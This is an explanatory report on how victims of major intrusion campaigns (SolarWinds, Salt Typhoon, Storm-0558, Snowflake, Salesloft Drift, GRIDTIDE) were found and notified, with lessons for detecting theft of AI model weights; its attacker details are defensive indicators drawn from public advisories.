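By the time FireEye investigated the second phone, other organisations had encountered the same intruders. Volexity (2020), a security firm, had worked on three major incidents involving a group it called Dark Halo. The group rarely used malware and returned about once a week to copy emails. In the second incident it got past the extra login check on a webmail account, and in the third it came in through SolarWinds' Orion software. Volexity had enough evidence to recognise the group across incidents, but it published this account on 14 December, the day after FireEye's report. It had probably seen what the intruders did without finding out how they got in, since it would presumably have warned other SolarWinds customers if it had known before then that an update contained a backdoor.

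FireEye had several advantages over an outside investigator like Volexity. It was investigating its own network, where it had already installed recording tools, and it could keep about 100 experienced people on the case for weeks. An outside investigator depends on what the client has recorded and how long the client will pay. Few clients would have paid investigators to read a million lines of a reputable company's software on the suspicion that one server was involved.

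These advantages do not fully explain why FireEye found the backdoor, because the attackers also targeted other security companies. Netresec's list of second-stage targets includes Palo Alto Networks, Fidelis and Qualys, and Palo Alto Networks later announced that attackers had tried to use the backdoor against it. All three companies employ people who can analyse malware, yet the backdoor remained unknown until December. FireEye may have investigated further because it had a confirmed theft and could reconstruct most of it, but not the first step. A company that blocks an intrusion early, or sees only one odd connection from a monitoring server, has less reason to analyse the server's software.

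Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, pointed out that the US government's multibillion-dollar cybersecurity operation had also missed the campaign, and he asked whether everyone would still be unaware of it if FireEye had not come forward. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a training company, suggested to KrebsOnSecurity that the attackers had ranked their targets and begun with valuable ones whose defenders were unlikely to catch them. This is a guess, but it would help explain why nobody found the backdoor for about nine months.

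Others had also noticed Aurora or its attackers before Google did. Perlroth writes that Mandiant had encountered the group before and that the National Security Agency was tracking it under a classified name. According to The Washington Times, somebody first discovered the attack in the summer of 2009, months before Google raised the alarm. A US official quoted in the same article would not explain how the government had linked the attack to China, because doing so would make later attacks harder to identify. Each of these observers knew something about the attackers that could have helped a victim, but Google still had to discover the intrusion itself.

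### Publicity or a shared component

FireEye made two announcements five days apart, which helps to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of finding the backdoor. On 8 December, it announced that a capable state was attacking companies like itself. It also released 500 countermeasures, but these were for detecting its stolen tools, and by February Mandia had seen no evidence that any attacker had used those tools. A company with the same intruder in its network could have applied all 500 countermeasures and found nothing. On 13 December, FireEye named a program, its affected versions and a domain, and organisations began to find the backdoor at once. Belkin, which makes network equipment, told The Wall Street Journal that it removed the backdoor immediately after the government's alert that day.

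The shared program mattered more because the attackers often used separate servers for each victim, which left fewer addresses to match. Mandia told Congress that the victims did not know about the breach until law enforcement or a business partner such as FireEye or Microsoft notified them.

But the finding also had to reach those victims. FireEye published the technical details, so US agencies had to disconnect Orion within about a day, and researchers with no connection to SolarWinds could decode the lookups and contact victims. Netresec spent a week doing this in January and found that many of the organisations already knew. If FireEye had told only SolarWinds, SolarWinds would have had to warn up to 18,000 customers by itself, and the risk of lawsuits and lost sales would have given it reasons to say as little as possible.

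Publicity played a smaller role in Aurora. Google had its list of victims before it published anything, and it could have notified all of them in private. Its public post may have made it easier for others to admit a breach, as a member of Google's security team argued in Security Boulevard's *Hacking Google* (2022). Adobe announced its own investigation on the same day. But only a handful of the companies on the list followed, and a company that publicly admits a breach may already have known about it.

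A shared component does not always reveal other victims either. Many Aurora victims used Internet Explorer and Perforce, but neither could show who had been breached, because almost every company had Internet Explorer and Perforce had thousands of customers. Perforce (2010) replied to McAfee that hackers looking for intellectual property would go where companies store it. Its software held the code the thieves wanted, and every company with valuable code had something similar. The Orion update was better evidence because the attackers had changed the program itself, and an ordinary customer had no innocent reason to have the changed file.

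Mandia and Smith did not want the discovery of the next breach like SolarWinds to depend on a company's willingness to go public. Mandia said that fear of lawsuits, falling share prices and bad publicity kept victims quiet, and he proposed a confidential reporting system modelled on the one US pilots use to report safety problems without fear of punishment. Smith asked Congress to require some kind of notification. Walker uses Aurora to argue for openness, but he also warned that companies can rely too heavily on sharing information when they should be building more secure systems.

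Members of a confidential system would still need indicators to match. Warner told the hearing that investigators had found that the campaign also hit organisations that did not use SolarWinds' tools. Those organisations had no Orion version to check and no SUNBURST lookups to decode, so investigators had to find them through other traces.

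## Salt Typhoon in the telephone carriers

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that spied on telephone and internet companies for years. The carriers had no altered program in common that each could look for, as SolarWinds' customers had with Orion. US investigators learned how far the campaign reached by examining servers the group had rented, much as Google had found the other Aurora victims by looking inside a computer in Taiwan. But the investigators started from break-ins at federal agencies, and the carriers have said little about what happened on their networks.

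### What the intruders reached

A carrier's largest routers forward traffic for millions of people and many other networks. The joint advisory *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2025) describes how the intruders took over such routers. They mostly used publicly known flaws, including one from 2018, and the agencies had not seen them use any previously unknown flaws. They also tried weak logins, such as "cisco" for both the username and the password.

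Once inside a router, the intruders could use its own functions to copy passing traffic. They especially wanted the messages sent when administrators log in to network equipment. In at least one case, the router's settings stored the encryption key for these messages in an easily reversible form. With an administrator's password, the intruders could move on to other routers. They could also cross into other companies' networks over the private links between carriers.

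The Salt Typhoon hackers left few traces. They cleared logs or stopped routers from sending them to a central server, and some of their methods made their connections appear to come from inside the carrier's own network. They hid outgoing data among the traffic of very busy machines.

The intruders also reached the carriers' lawful-intercept systems, according to Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say*. US law requires carriers to have these systems so that investigators with a court order can monitor a suspect's communications. Claims Journal's *T-Mobile Engineers Spotted Hackers Running Commands on Routers*, a Bloomberg News report, cites two people who said the intruders had seen details of surveillance targets. A foreign intelligence service could use such details to learn which of its agents the United States was watching. The intruders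 spied on the communications of a small number of people in politics, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff. China has repeatedly denied involvement.

Estimates of how long the campaign lasted differ. Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon breach was first detected on federal networks, CISA head says* reported in January 2025 that it had probably run for one to two years before anyone discovered it. The joint advisory dates the attackers' operations to at least 2021, and the FBI dates them to 2019, according to *‘Salt Typhoon’ hacking campaign spreads across the globe* (Nusca, 2025). The earlier dates may refer to the group's operations worldwide, while the shorter estimate may refer to its time inside US carriers.

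### From federal networks to the carriers

Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, explained the discovery in January 2025. CISA employs threat hunters, analysts who search networks for intruders that automatic alarms have missed. They had found suspicious activity on federal networks and treated it as a separate campaign with a different name. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Easterly said they then connected what they saw at two civilian federal agencies.

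The attackers worked from virtual private servers, which are rentable shares of a machine in a data centre. In CISA's *Strengthening America’s Resilience Against the PRC Cyber Threats*, Easterly wrote that the federal findings, along with tips from industry, enabled law enforcement to obtain images, or complete copies, of these servers. CyberScoop's *CISA director says threat hunters spotted Salt Typhoon on federal networks* reports that the government got access through court orders. The images showed how broad the campaign was, and officials used them to warn known and suspected victims and offer them technical help.

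Easterly did not say what the images contained. A server that attackers use against many organisations may hold stolen files, lists of targets or records of its connections, and any of these could identify a victim that had not noticed the breach. Investigators can lawfully examine such a server with a court order, and the attackers may keep using it if the hosting company copies it without alerting them.

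Unlike any private company in this case, CISA could compare evidence from several federal bodies, because it watches over all of their networks. A single body might have thought its own break-in was isolated. No organisation has similar oversight of the frontier developers' networks.

Easterly's account has gaps. She declined to say when or how CISA first saw the intruders, so outsiders cannot work out how long the carriers waited for a warning. She also did not say who in industry supplied the tips, though those tips may have mattered as much as the federal evidence. And she was presenting the case as an example of what had improved under her leadership. CISA's early sighting did not keep the group out of the carriers, and for some time the agency did not know what it had found.

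### What T-Mobile found on its own routers

T-Mobile caught a similar intruder without a government warning. Jeff Simon, its chief security officer, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company began receiving intelligence about Salt Typhoon in the summer of 2024. Its staff searched their systems for the group's known methods, and outside partners checked their own intelligence for signs of data leaving T-Mobile's network, but neither found anything.

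That autumn, T-Mobile's engineers noticed unauthorised users running commands on some of its routers, apparently to learn how the network was laid out. Simon told Bloomberg that the behaviour was not inherently malicious but was unusual enough to investigate, and that some of the commands were already associated with Salt Typhoon. T-Mobile discovered the intruders less than ten days after they became active. The intruders had tried to reach under 1% of its routers.

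The engineers traced the activity to a wireline provider, a company whose cable network carried some of T-Mobile's traffic. Nobody at that provider had any reason to log in to T-Mobile's routers. *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* (Simon, 2024) announced that T-Mobile had cut the connection because it believed the provider's network had been compromised and might still be. T-Mobile did not name the provider.

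Shared intelligence played a smaller part in the detection than T-Mobile's own monitoring. T-Mobile found no sign of earlier attempts, so the summer searches probably failed because the intruders had not yet arrived. But its staff had learned from other victims' descriptions which commands to worry about. The finding also pointed to a second victim, because the intruders had used one carrier's network to reach another's.

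T-Mobile told the government and other carriers what it had found, including how the intruders had reached its routers without using a software flaw. Simon would not describe this route publicly because he did not want the attackers to know what T-Mobile had learned. Other carriers had reportedly found their intruders only after months or years, when it is very hard to establish how someone first got in. In August 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that how the attackers got in was still a critical information gap, and asked organisations to send them details. T-Mobile was one of the few companies that could provide such details, because it had detected its intruders early.

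T-Mobile was the first carrier to publicly describe possible signs of Salt Typhoon, according to Claims Journal, though it never confirmed who the intruder was. It also had the most flattering account to give. After acknowledging eight data breaches between 2018 and early 2023, it could report that its defences had worked. A carrier that had failed to detect Salt Typhoon for a year would have found it harder to be so open.

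### What other organisations could search for

Agencies from 13 countries issued the joint advisory on 27 August 2025. It lists about 90 internet addresses that the attackers used between August 2021 and June 2025. NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the attackers may no longer use some of them, and advise recipients to check an address before blocking it. A carrier that kept its logs for a year and searched them on the day of publication would have missed any activity before late August 2024, which covers the first three years of the period.

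A router's settings can preserve evidence for longer than its logs. The attackers often added their own addresses to a list of permitted connections, usually named "access-list 20", or 50 or 10 if 20 was taken. They opened remote logins on unusual port numbers that followed a pattern, such as five digits ending in 22. They gave files of captured traffic names like "mycap.pcap". An honest administrator might do any one of these things, so a match is only a reason to examine the router. The attackers sometimes restored the original settings before they left, in which case a later check would find nothing.

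The advisory includes file hashes for four programs that the attackers used to move stolen data. Two of the programs have similar code and similar traces of the folders where they were built, so the agencies think one developer probably wrote both. This is useful when two victims find different programs, because comparing file hashes alone would not connect the programs.

Some of the recommended checks work best if two carriers cooperate. For example, the agencies tell carriers to look for unexplained tunnels (encrypted or disguised connections) between their own network and another company's. Each carrier sees one end of such a tunnel, and a phone call may be enough to establish whether either carrier's engineers set it up. If neither did, both carriers have probably found an intruder.

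However, a hasty response can warn the attackers. They often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to learn whether anyone had noticed them, as APT10 had done at HPE. The agencies caution that when one company removes the attackers, they may hide their access at others. Carriers therefore had good reason to keep their investigations out of the news, but also to tell one another before acting.

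### How the number of known victims grew

In early December 2024 the public count was eight US telecoms companies, and US officials raised it to nine by the end of the month. By then the government had also notified several hundred organisations that they might be at risk. On 27 August 2025, the day of the joint advisory, Brett Leatherman of the FBI gave reporters much larger figures. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reports that the FBI had told at least 600 organisations that the group was interested in their systems. Digital Watch's *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans' data* puts the number of compromised US organisations at around 200. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, still counted at least nine major US carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen.

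| Date of the figure | Number | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early December 2024 | At least 8 | Breached US telecoms companies | Cybersecurity Dive |
| Late December 2024 | At least 9 | Breached US telecoms companies | Cybersecurity Dive |
| December 2024 | Several hundred | Organisations warned that they might be at risk | Nextgov/FCW |
| August 2025 | About 200 | Compromised US organisations in all sectors | Digital Watch |
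| August 2025 | At least 600 | Organisations the FBI told of the group's interest | Defense One |
| November 2026 | At least 9 | Breached major US telephone and broadband providers | Gallagher |

The figure of nine covers only telecoms companies, while the figure of 200 covers every sector, including transport and lodging, so the rise does not mean that investigators found 191 more carriers. The figure of 200 is also uncertain, because SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) describes these companies only as targets. The 600 notifications went to organisations that had attracted the group's interest, some of which may never have been breached. The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon in their advisory because the activity they investigated only partly overlaps with what security companies call by that name.

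According to Defense One, CISA and the FBI had different lists of affected companies. The National Security Agency had concluded that the cable company Comcast was probably a victim, and CISA believed that the group might have compromised Digital Realty, which runs more than 300 data centres. Neither company responded to the reporters' questions. One person said that CISA should have contacted both companies several times since December 2024, but it was unclear whether CISA and the companies had stayed in regular contact.

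Digital Realty's clients include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nvidia. An analyst told Defense One that an intruder in one of its data centres might be able to watch data moving between a client's storage and the cloud, and that this data may be less protected because it does not cross the public internet. No one has reported that Salt Typhoon took anything from these clients. A frontier developer that keeps model weights in rented data centres would still want to know about a suspected intruder there. In this case, two agencies had different lists of whom to notify.

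Reports of possible new victims continued in 2026. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* relays a Financial Times report that Salt Typhoon had accessed email systems used by the staff of several House committees, in an intrusion discovered in December 2025. In March, Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, reported a suspected intrusion into an FBI system for managing wiretaps, but it was unclear whether Salt Typhoon was involved.

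That August, a congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). This is weak evidence against the carrier, since internet traffic regularly crosses the networks of companies that have no other involvement in it.

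### What the carriers told one another and the public

The carriers seem to have been more open with each other than with the public. Simon told Bloomberg in late 2024 that they had been sharing more information in recent months, though he could not promise that all of them shared equally. He called Verizon a standout partner. That November, executives of AT&T, Lumen and T-Mobile attended a White House meeting about the intrusions. Several major carriers later announced that the hackers were no longer in their networks.

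Marc Rogers, a telecoms security expert, told Defense One that he and others in the industry had little confidence that the carriers had removed the attackers. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing in 2025 that the attackers were still inside the networks. The carriers may well be right about their own networks, but a company can only report that it has found no intruder, and this group was good at deleting evidence.

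Shared indicators can reveal a breach only if the organisations that receive them look for them. One unnamed person told Defense One that outside lawyers at two major telecoms providers had instructed incident-response staff not to look for signs of Salt Typhoon. The claim is plausible because a confirmed breach can bring lawsuits and reporting duties, but it rests on a single source who did not identify the companies. If it is true, the indicators that others shared were useless at those two companies, and other carriers could have taken their silence to mean that they had searched and found nothing.

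In February 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell accused AT&T and Verizon of withholding the evidence for their assurances that their networks were secure. Broadband Breakfast's *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry* (2026) reports that she had spent months asking for supporting documents. She wrote that the companies pointed to reviews by Mandiant but refused to hand them over and stopped Mandiant from releasing them. AT&T declined to comment, and Verizon did not immediately respond.

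The carriers had a fair case against publishing detailed security reviews, which could help an attacker. That risk does not explain why they could not show the reviews to a senator in confidence, or release a summary of what Mandiant had searched and for which period. Without at least that much, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews would have found an intruder who had cleared the logs.

The carriers also escaped a legal duty to secure their networks. The Federal Communications Commission had imposed this duty after the intrusions by reinterpreting a wiretapping law. Its new chairman, Brendan Carr, withdrew it in late 2025, calling it neither lawful nor effective. He relied instead on voluntary agreements in which the major carriers promised to coordinate their defences.

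### The inquiry that ended early

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that examined major cyber incidents so that others could learn from them, might have settled some of these questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) notes that the government never convened the board for SolarWinds. The board began investigating the telecoms intrusions, but the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, during the inquiry. Lawmakers have asked the administration to restore it.

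A full review could have established when CISA first saw the intruders, what the industry tips contained and when each carrier learned of its breach. Much of this knowledge may now be scattered, since Reid and colleagues report that the FBI's director pushed out some of the experts who had overseen the bureau's response to Salt Typhoon.

The government had been secretive about the sector even before the intrusions became public. Gallagher describes a June 2022 report, written for CISA, that found major structural weaknesses in US telecoms networks. CISA withheld it for four years, until a lawsuit led to its release. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. It is hard to know whether he is right, because two former officials said that the attackers had not broken in through SS7, an old signalling system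 that was among the weaknesses in the report. One of them said that the attackers had used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance.

### A sharing centre with eight members

Eight carriers founded their own ISAC in May 2026, saying that no single company can see every threat. AT&T's *Eight Leading U.S. Communications Firms Form C2 ISAC to Strengthen Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) lists them as AT&T, Charter, Comcast, Cox, Lumen, T-Mobile, Verizon and Zayo. Their chief information security officers form the ISAC's first board, and its executive director, Valerie Moon, previously held senior posts at CISA and the FBI. The ISAC expected to begin work in June.

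The sector already had a centre, founded in 1984, that brings companies together with government agencies. The new one is only for private companies, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Analysis & Implications of the Communications Cybersecurity Information Sharing and Analysis Center*. Its members may speak more freely without officials present, particularly while senators are demanding their security reviews. Their networks also connect to each other, so they can check both ends of a suspicious link. Smaller carriers gain less unless the founders admit them or pass on what they learn. The wireline provider in T-Mobile's case shows that an intruder can use one carrier's network to reach another's.

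There are about as many frontier AI developers as founders of the new centre, and they compete just as directly. The carriers set up the centre only after a severe breach, and took more than a year and a half to do so. Even if the centre had existed in 2024, its members could not have obtained court orders for the contents of the attackers' servers, so they would still have needed the government to share that evidence.

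## Campaigns against shared cloud platforms and how the victims were counted

A cloud platform holds records for all of its customers, so when one reports a break-in, the platform can look for the same trace in every other account and may have a list of victims within days. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, each telephone carrier could search only its own routers, and investigators needed court orders to learn who else the group had reached. The platform's list may be incomplete, depending on how the attackers got in and which records the platform kept. Attackers used forged credentials against Microsoft's email customers in 2023, stolen passwords against customers of the data company Snowflake in 2024, and access tokens from a sales tool called Drift in 2025.

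### The log that only some customers had

In May and June 2023, an espionage group with ties to the Chinese government read mail in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, including the mailboxes of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and Google has linked it to the group behind Operation Aurora. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

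The US State Department noticed odd access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, an alert rule nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi went off several times. The department's security team had listed every application that normally opened department mailboxes and written the rule to report departures from that pattern. The rule had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

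The rule relied on the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailboxes. Microsoft supplied this log only with a more expensive licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Even among organisations with the licence, few analysed the log in detail because it is so large. State's team, however, had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. CISA later imitated the theft in a test and concluded that the attackers could not have avoided leaving entries in this log, so other victims could have found the same evidence if they had recorded it.

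### One signing key behind every break-in

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or infected State's devices. On 26 June it discovered that the group was forging login tokens. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the login system issues a token, a piece of data that works as a pass for later requests. This system signs the token with a secret cryptographic key, and the mail system checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and was using it to sign its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw the mail system also accepted it for organisations' accounts. This let the group open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

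Searching for uses of the stolen key was also an excellent way to trace the intrusion. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021, and its own login system no longer signed anything with it, so any use had to come from the thief. After Microsoft revoked the key, the group kept trying to sign with it, and these failed attempts helped Microsoft see how far the access had reached.

Microsoft counted 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts as victims, at least 391 of them in the United States. It believes it knows exactly how many people the group targeted. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* also mentions 25 organisations, in its summary of Microsoft's 2023 statements.) The list took time to complete. Microsoft first told Britain's NCSC about three affected accounts and later found more British victims. The US State Department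 had found twelve of its own affected accounts by 24 June, and discovered one more by analysing a copy of a server the attackers had rented.

### Victims who could not check the list

The US Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on fuller logging for the department, but this recorded only activity from that day on. Nobody had collected the earlier records because the department did not have the expensive licence. Microsoft initially told Commerce that the theft took place on 21 June, but other internal logs, parts of which it shared later, showed access from 6 June. British victims had no fuller logs either, so the NCSC could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

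Microsoft cannot be sure when the campaign began. It dated the first access to 15 May, but the State Department reported the break-in on 16 June, and Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier. If it did, the list of victims could omit a mailbox that the group read only in April.

Many of the people on the list did not realise they were victims. Microsoft warned them by text message, email and pop-up, but some mistook the warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought an email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. He learned of the breach only when the FBI contacted him a month later. Legal restrictions initially kept Microsoft from telling government agencies which of their employees' personal accounts the group had entered. The FBI obtained the US victims'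 details on 10 July and later arranged to notify every account owner it could identify. The board recommended that phones display such warnings as recognisably as amber alerts, the emergency messages US authorities send about abducted children.

### Snowflake and the stolen passwords

Snowflake stores and analyses large databases for other companies. In 2024 criminals logged in to its customers' accounts with valid usernames and passwords. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Executive Edition* (2025) reports that these came from infostealers, malware that collects the passwords saved on an infected computer. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies ‘potentially exposed’ in Snowflake-related attacks, Mandiant says* reports that some of the passwords were several years old and that the accounts did not require a second login step. In several cases the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also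 used it for games and pirated software.

The first clue came from outside Snowflake. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that in April 2024 Mandiant received intelligence about stolen database records and traced them to one organisation's Snowflake account. By 14 May, Mandiant had found several affected customers. Snowflake says it first became aware of the activity on 23 May, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but CyberScoop reports that Snowflake and Mandiant notified law enforcement on 22 May.

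Two of Snowflake's customers had noticed intrusions by then. The bank Santander reported on 14 May that someone had accessed its customers' data, and Ticketmaster's parent company saw unauthorised activity in a cloud database on 20 May. If Snowflake's date is right, the company had not yet connected these cases, although only it had records of all its customers' accounts.

The criminals entered each Snowflake account with that customer's own password, so Snowflake had no single stolen key to search for. But they did reuse some tools. SecurityWeek reports that they used Snowflake's website, its standard command-line program and a common database tool, all of which legitimate customers also use. They also explored accounts with their own program, which Mandiant calls FrostBite. The Stack reports that this program connected under a distinctive name, which Snowflake warned customers to check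 for. A match was strong evidence of an intruder, but the criminals could have renamed the program in seconds, and a customer whose data they had taken through the website might find no match.

CISA's *Snowflake Recommends Customers Take Steps to Prevent Unauthorized Access* (2024) asked customers to search for malicious activity themselves and report what they found. Customers could check things that Snowflake could not, such as whether an employee was travelling on the day of a login from abroad.

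By 10 June, Snowflake and Mandiant had notified about 165 organisations that they were potentially exposed, according to CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With ‘Significant’ Data Theft In Attacks*. Mandiant's chief technology officer said that the criminals had accessed over 100 customers' accounts, so as many as 60 or so of the warnings may have gone to organisations with no intruder, though news reports often count all 165 as victims. The number of victims who received no warning is harder to determine. About 80% of the accounts that the criminals entered had passwords already known to have leaked. Investigators could have found many potential victims by comparing Snowflake's customers with collections of stolen passwords, but this would have missed the other 20%.

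In July 2024, a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2024) asked Snowflake how it had identified the breached accounts and why it had not detected the thefts in time to stop them. Snowflake maintained that it had promptly informed the "limited number" of customers it thought were affected, and that nobody had breached its platform. CrowdStrike and Mandiant, which investigated with Snowflake, agreed that the platform had not been breached. That finding matters for liability, but it does not explain why Snowflake heard of the campaign weeks after it began. A provider that looks only for attacks on its own systems will miss a thief who logs in as a customer.

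### Salesloft Drift and the borrowed tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Its customers could connect it to Salesforce, the platform where they kept records about their own clients. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token that let it read the customer's Salesforce data without a password. In 2025, someone stole these tokens and could then access whatever Drift could.

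In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August, but do not explain who noticed them first. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. This cut off the thief's access to every customer's Salesforce data at once, including that of any customer not yet recognised as a victim.

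All of the Salesforce thefts came through the Drift connection, so investigators knew which customers to examine. But Drift used the same tokens for its normal daily work, so a login with one of them didn't prove theft, and investigators had to identify the thief's requests by other signs. Larsen and colleagues published 20 internet addresses, 18 of them exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. They also listed names that the thief's programs had given when connecting, such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". A sales chatbot is unlikely to connect through Tor or use that name, so the two signs together were convincing evidence of theft.

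The thief deleted the query jobs after running them, but Salesforce's logs survived. Customers could search these logs for unusual activity by the Drift account. Larsen and colleagues told customers to open a support case with Salesforce to get the specific queries the thief had run.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the organisations they had identified, but the published count does not separate those that lost data from those that might have.

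Salesloft at first indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesforce's records would not have covered those mailboxes. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen.

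The thief also searched the Salesforce data for passwords and keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud and Snowflake. Companies sometimes paste such keys into support tickets. If the thief used an Amazon key, the next theft would appear in Amazon's logs as a valid login, and Salesforce could not detect it.

### When a platform can list nearly every victim

| Campaign | Known to have been entered | Warned or possibly affected |
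|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts (Cyber Safety Review Board) | No separate figure |
| Snowflake | Over 100 customers (Cybersecurity Dive) | About 165 organisations (CRN) |
| Salesloft Drift | No figure | Over 700 organisations (The Hacker News) |

Microsoft could give one number for both because its search term distinguished victims from other customers. Every break-in required a token signed with the stolen key, and no legitimate login used one. When attackers use an ordinary password, or a token that a legitimate program also uses, the platform has to judge whether each login is malicious. It can then warn some customers who weren't breached, as Snowflake and Mandiant may have done, or wait for proof and leave some victims uninformed.

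Even a perfect search term finds only what the logs still contain. Suppose a thief enters 100 customers' accounts once each, at an even pace over 120 days, and the platform keeps its logs for 30 days. A search on the last day finds 25 victims. If the thief instead returns to every account each week, the search finds all 100, but the campaign appears to have started three months later than it did. Spies who read someone's mail tend to come back, so short logs probably left a smaller share of victims off Microsoft's list than they would off a list of thefts that each took one visit, as stealing model weights may.

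Selling logs separately can also delay the discovery of a breach. Microsoft could still build its list of victims from internal records, but it started looking because the State Department, which had the expensive licence, had called. If State had bought a cheaper licence, the group might have read mail for much longer. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) describes the same weakness across cloud services. Several organisations discovered during an investigation that their subscription did not include the logs they had counted on.

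The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted providers to stop charging extra for security logs. It recommended that they record all access to customers' business data, including the provider's own access, and keep the records for at least six months. Six months is a large improvement on 30 days, but it is less than half the average time that BRICKSTORM intrusions went unnoticed.

### What a cloud host can see of model weights

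Frontier developers that rent computing power may keep their weights in a storage bucket, a container for files on the provider's machines. With the right logging, the bucket's records show each request for a file, and other logs show who changed the access settings and where network traffic went. Mandiant advises customers to confirm that access logging is on for every sensitive bucket. Unlike a developer, the provider can also search for an intruder's address or a stolen key across all its customers.

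But the provider may not know which files are the weights, or who should be reading them. Developers copy weights for good reasons, such as to start the model on a new group of machines. A one-terabyte transfer on a Sunday night may be a theft or a planned launch, and only the developer can easily tell which. The developer also knows what its programs are supposed to do inside the rented machines. The provider sees only that the account making the request was valid, while the developer can examine the laptop of the engineer who owns the account.

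One of Mandiant's cases shows how a thief can exploit this division. The thief found cloud access keys stored as plain text on a client's own network and used them to open the client's buckets. The thief then sent the data to a bucket they controlled on the same platform, so the transfer blended in with legitimate activity in the logs. A developer that watches for large transfers to the internet could miss such a theft. The provider hosts both ends, so it could check who rents the receiving bucket and whether other customers' data has arrived there. But it would need a reason to look, and contracts that allow it to tell the victims. In the Storm-0558 case, legal and contractual restrictions limited what Microsoft could tell even the government without the victims' consent.

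The theft of Microsoft's signing key, like the theft of source code in Aurora, is a close parallel to a theft of weights. Microsoft examined 46 possible explanations of how the thief got the key. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably come from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. By the end of the board's review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the key was stolen, because it did not have the logs.

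Microsoft discovered the theft only because the thief had to use the key on Microsoft's own service, where a customer noticed. Stolen weights run elsewhere, so their developer would not see them in use and has to catch the copying or find evidence of it later. The board recommended that providers log all access to signing keys and keep the records for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards, with ten years or more for some of the most valuable logs. A developer could do the same for every read of its weights. If another victim then shared an address or account name a year after the theft, the developer would still have records to search.

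## Security vendors that see many customers and warn them

A cloud provider can search its own service for an intruder, but most intruders also pass through laptops and servers that the provider does not run. Security vendors sell software that monitors those machines and reports which programs start and which addresses they contact. A vendor can use this telemetry to search for an intruder across all its customers' computers.

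### From one alert to 53 victims

Google's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) follows one such case from start to finish, a spying campaign against telephone companies and governments by a group that Google calls UNC2814 and suspects of links to China. Mandiant, which monitors customers' networks with Google's security software, received an alert from one customer's Linux server. A program called "xapt" had opened a command shell with full administrator rights, then run a command to check those rights, as attackers do to confirm that they control a machine. The name probably imitated an old tool for Debian, a version of Linux, but the server ran a different version, CentOS.

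Mandiant's analysts examined the alert, concluded that the activity was malicious and told the customer. The program was a new backdoor, GRIDTIDE, controlled through a Google spreadsheet. It read commands from cell A1, wrote the results into the cells below, and stored the victim's user name, machine name and internal address in cell V1. The victim's firewall would have recorded this only as traffic to Google.

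The vendor then turns the finding into a query and runs it on every customer's records. Google published several queries for GRIDTIDE. One looks for programs other than web browsers that contact certain parts of Google Sheets, and another looks for settings files in folders where they do not belong. Legitimate software can match either. Suppose that five of a vendor's 5,000 customers are infected, and that the first query finds all five but also matches legitimate programs at 2% of the others. That produces about 100 false matches, so only one match in 21 is real. If the second query also finds all five infected customers but matches only 1% of the 100 false matches, analysts have about six customers to examine by hand.

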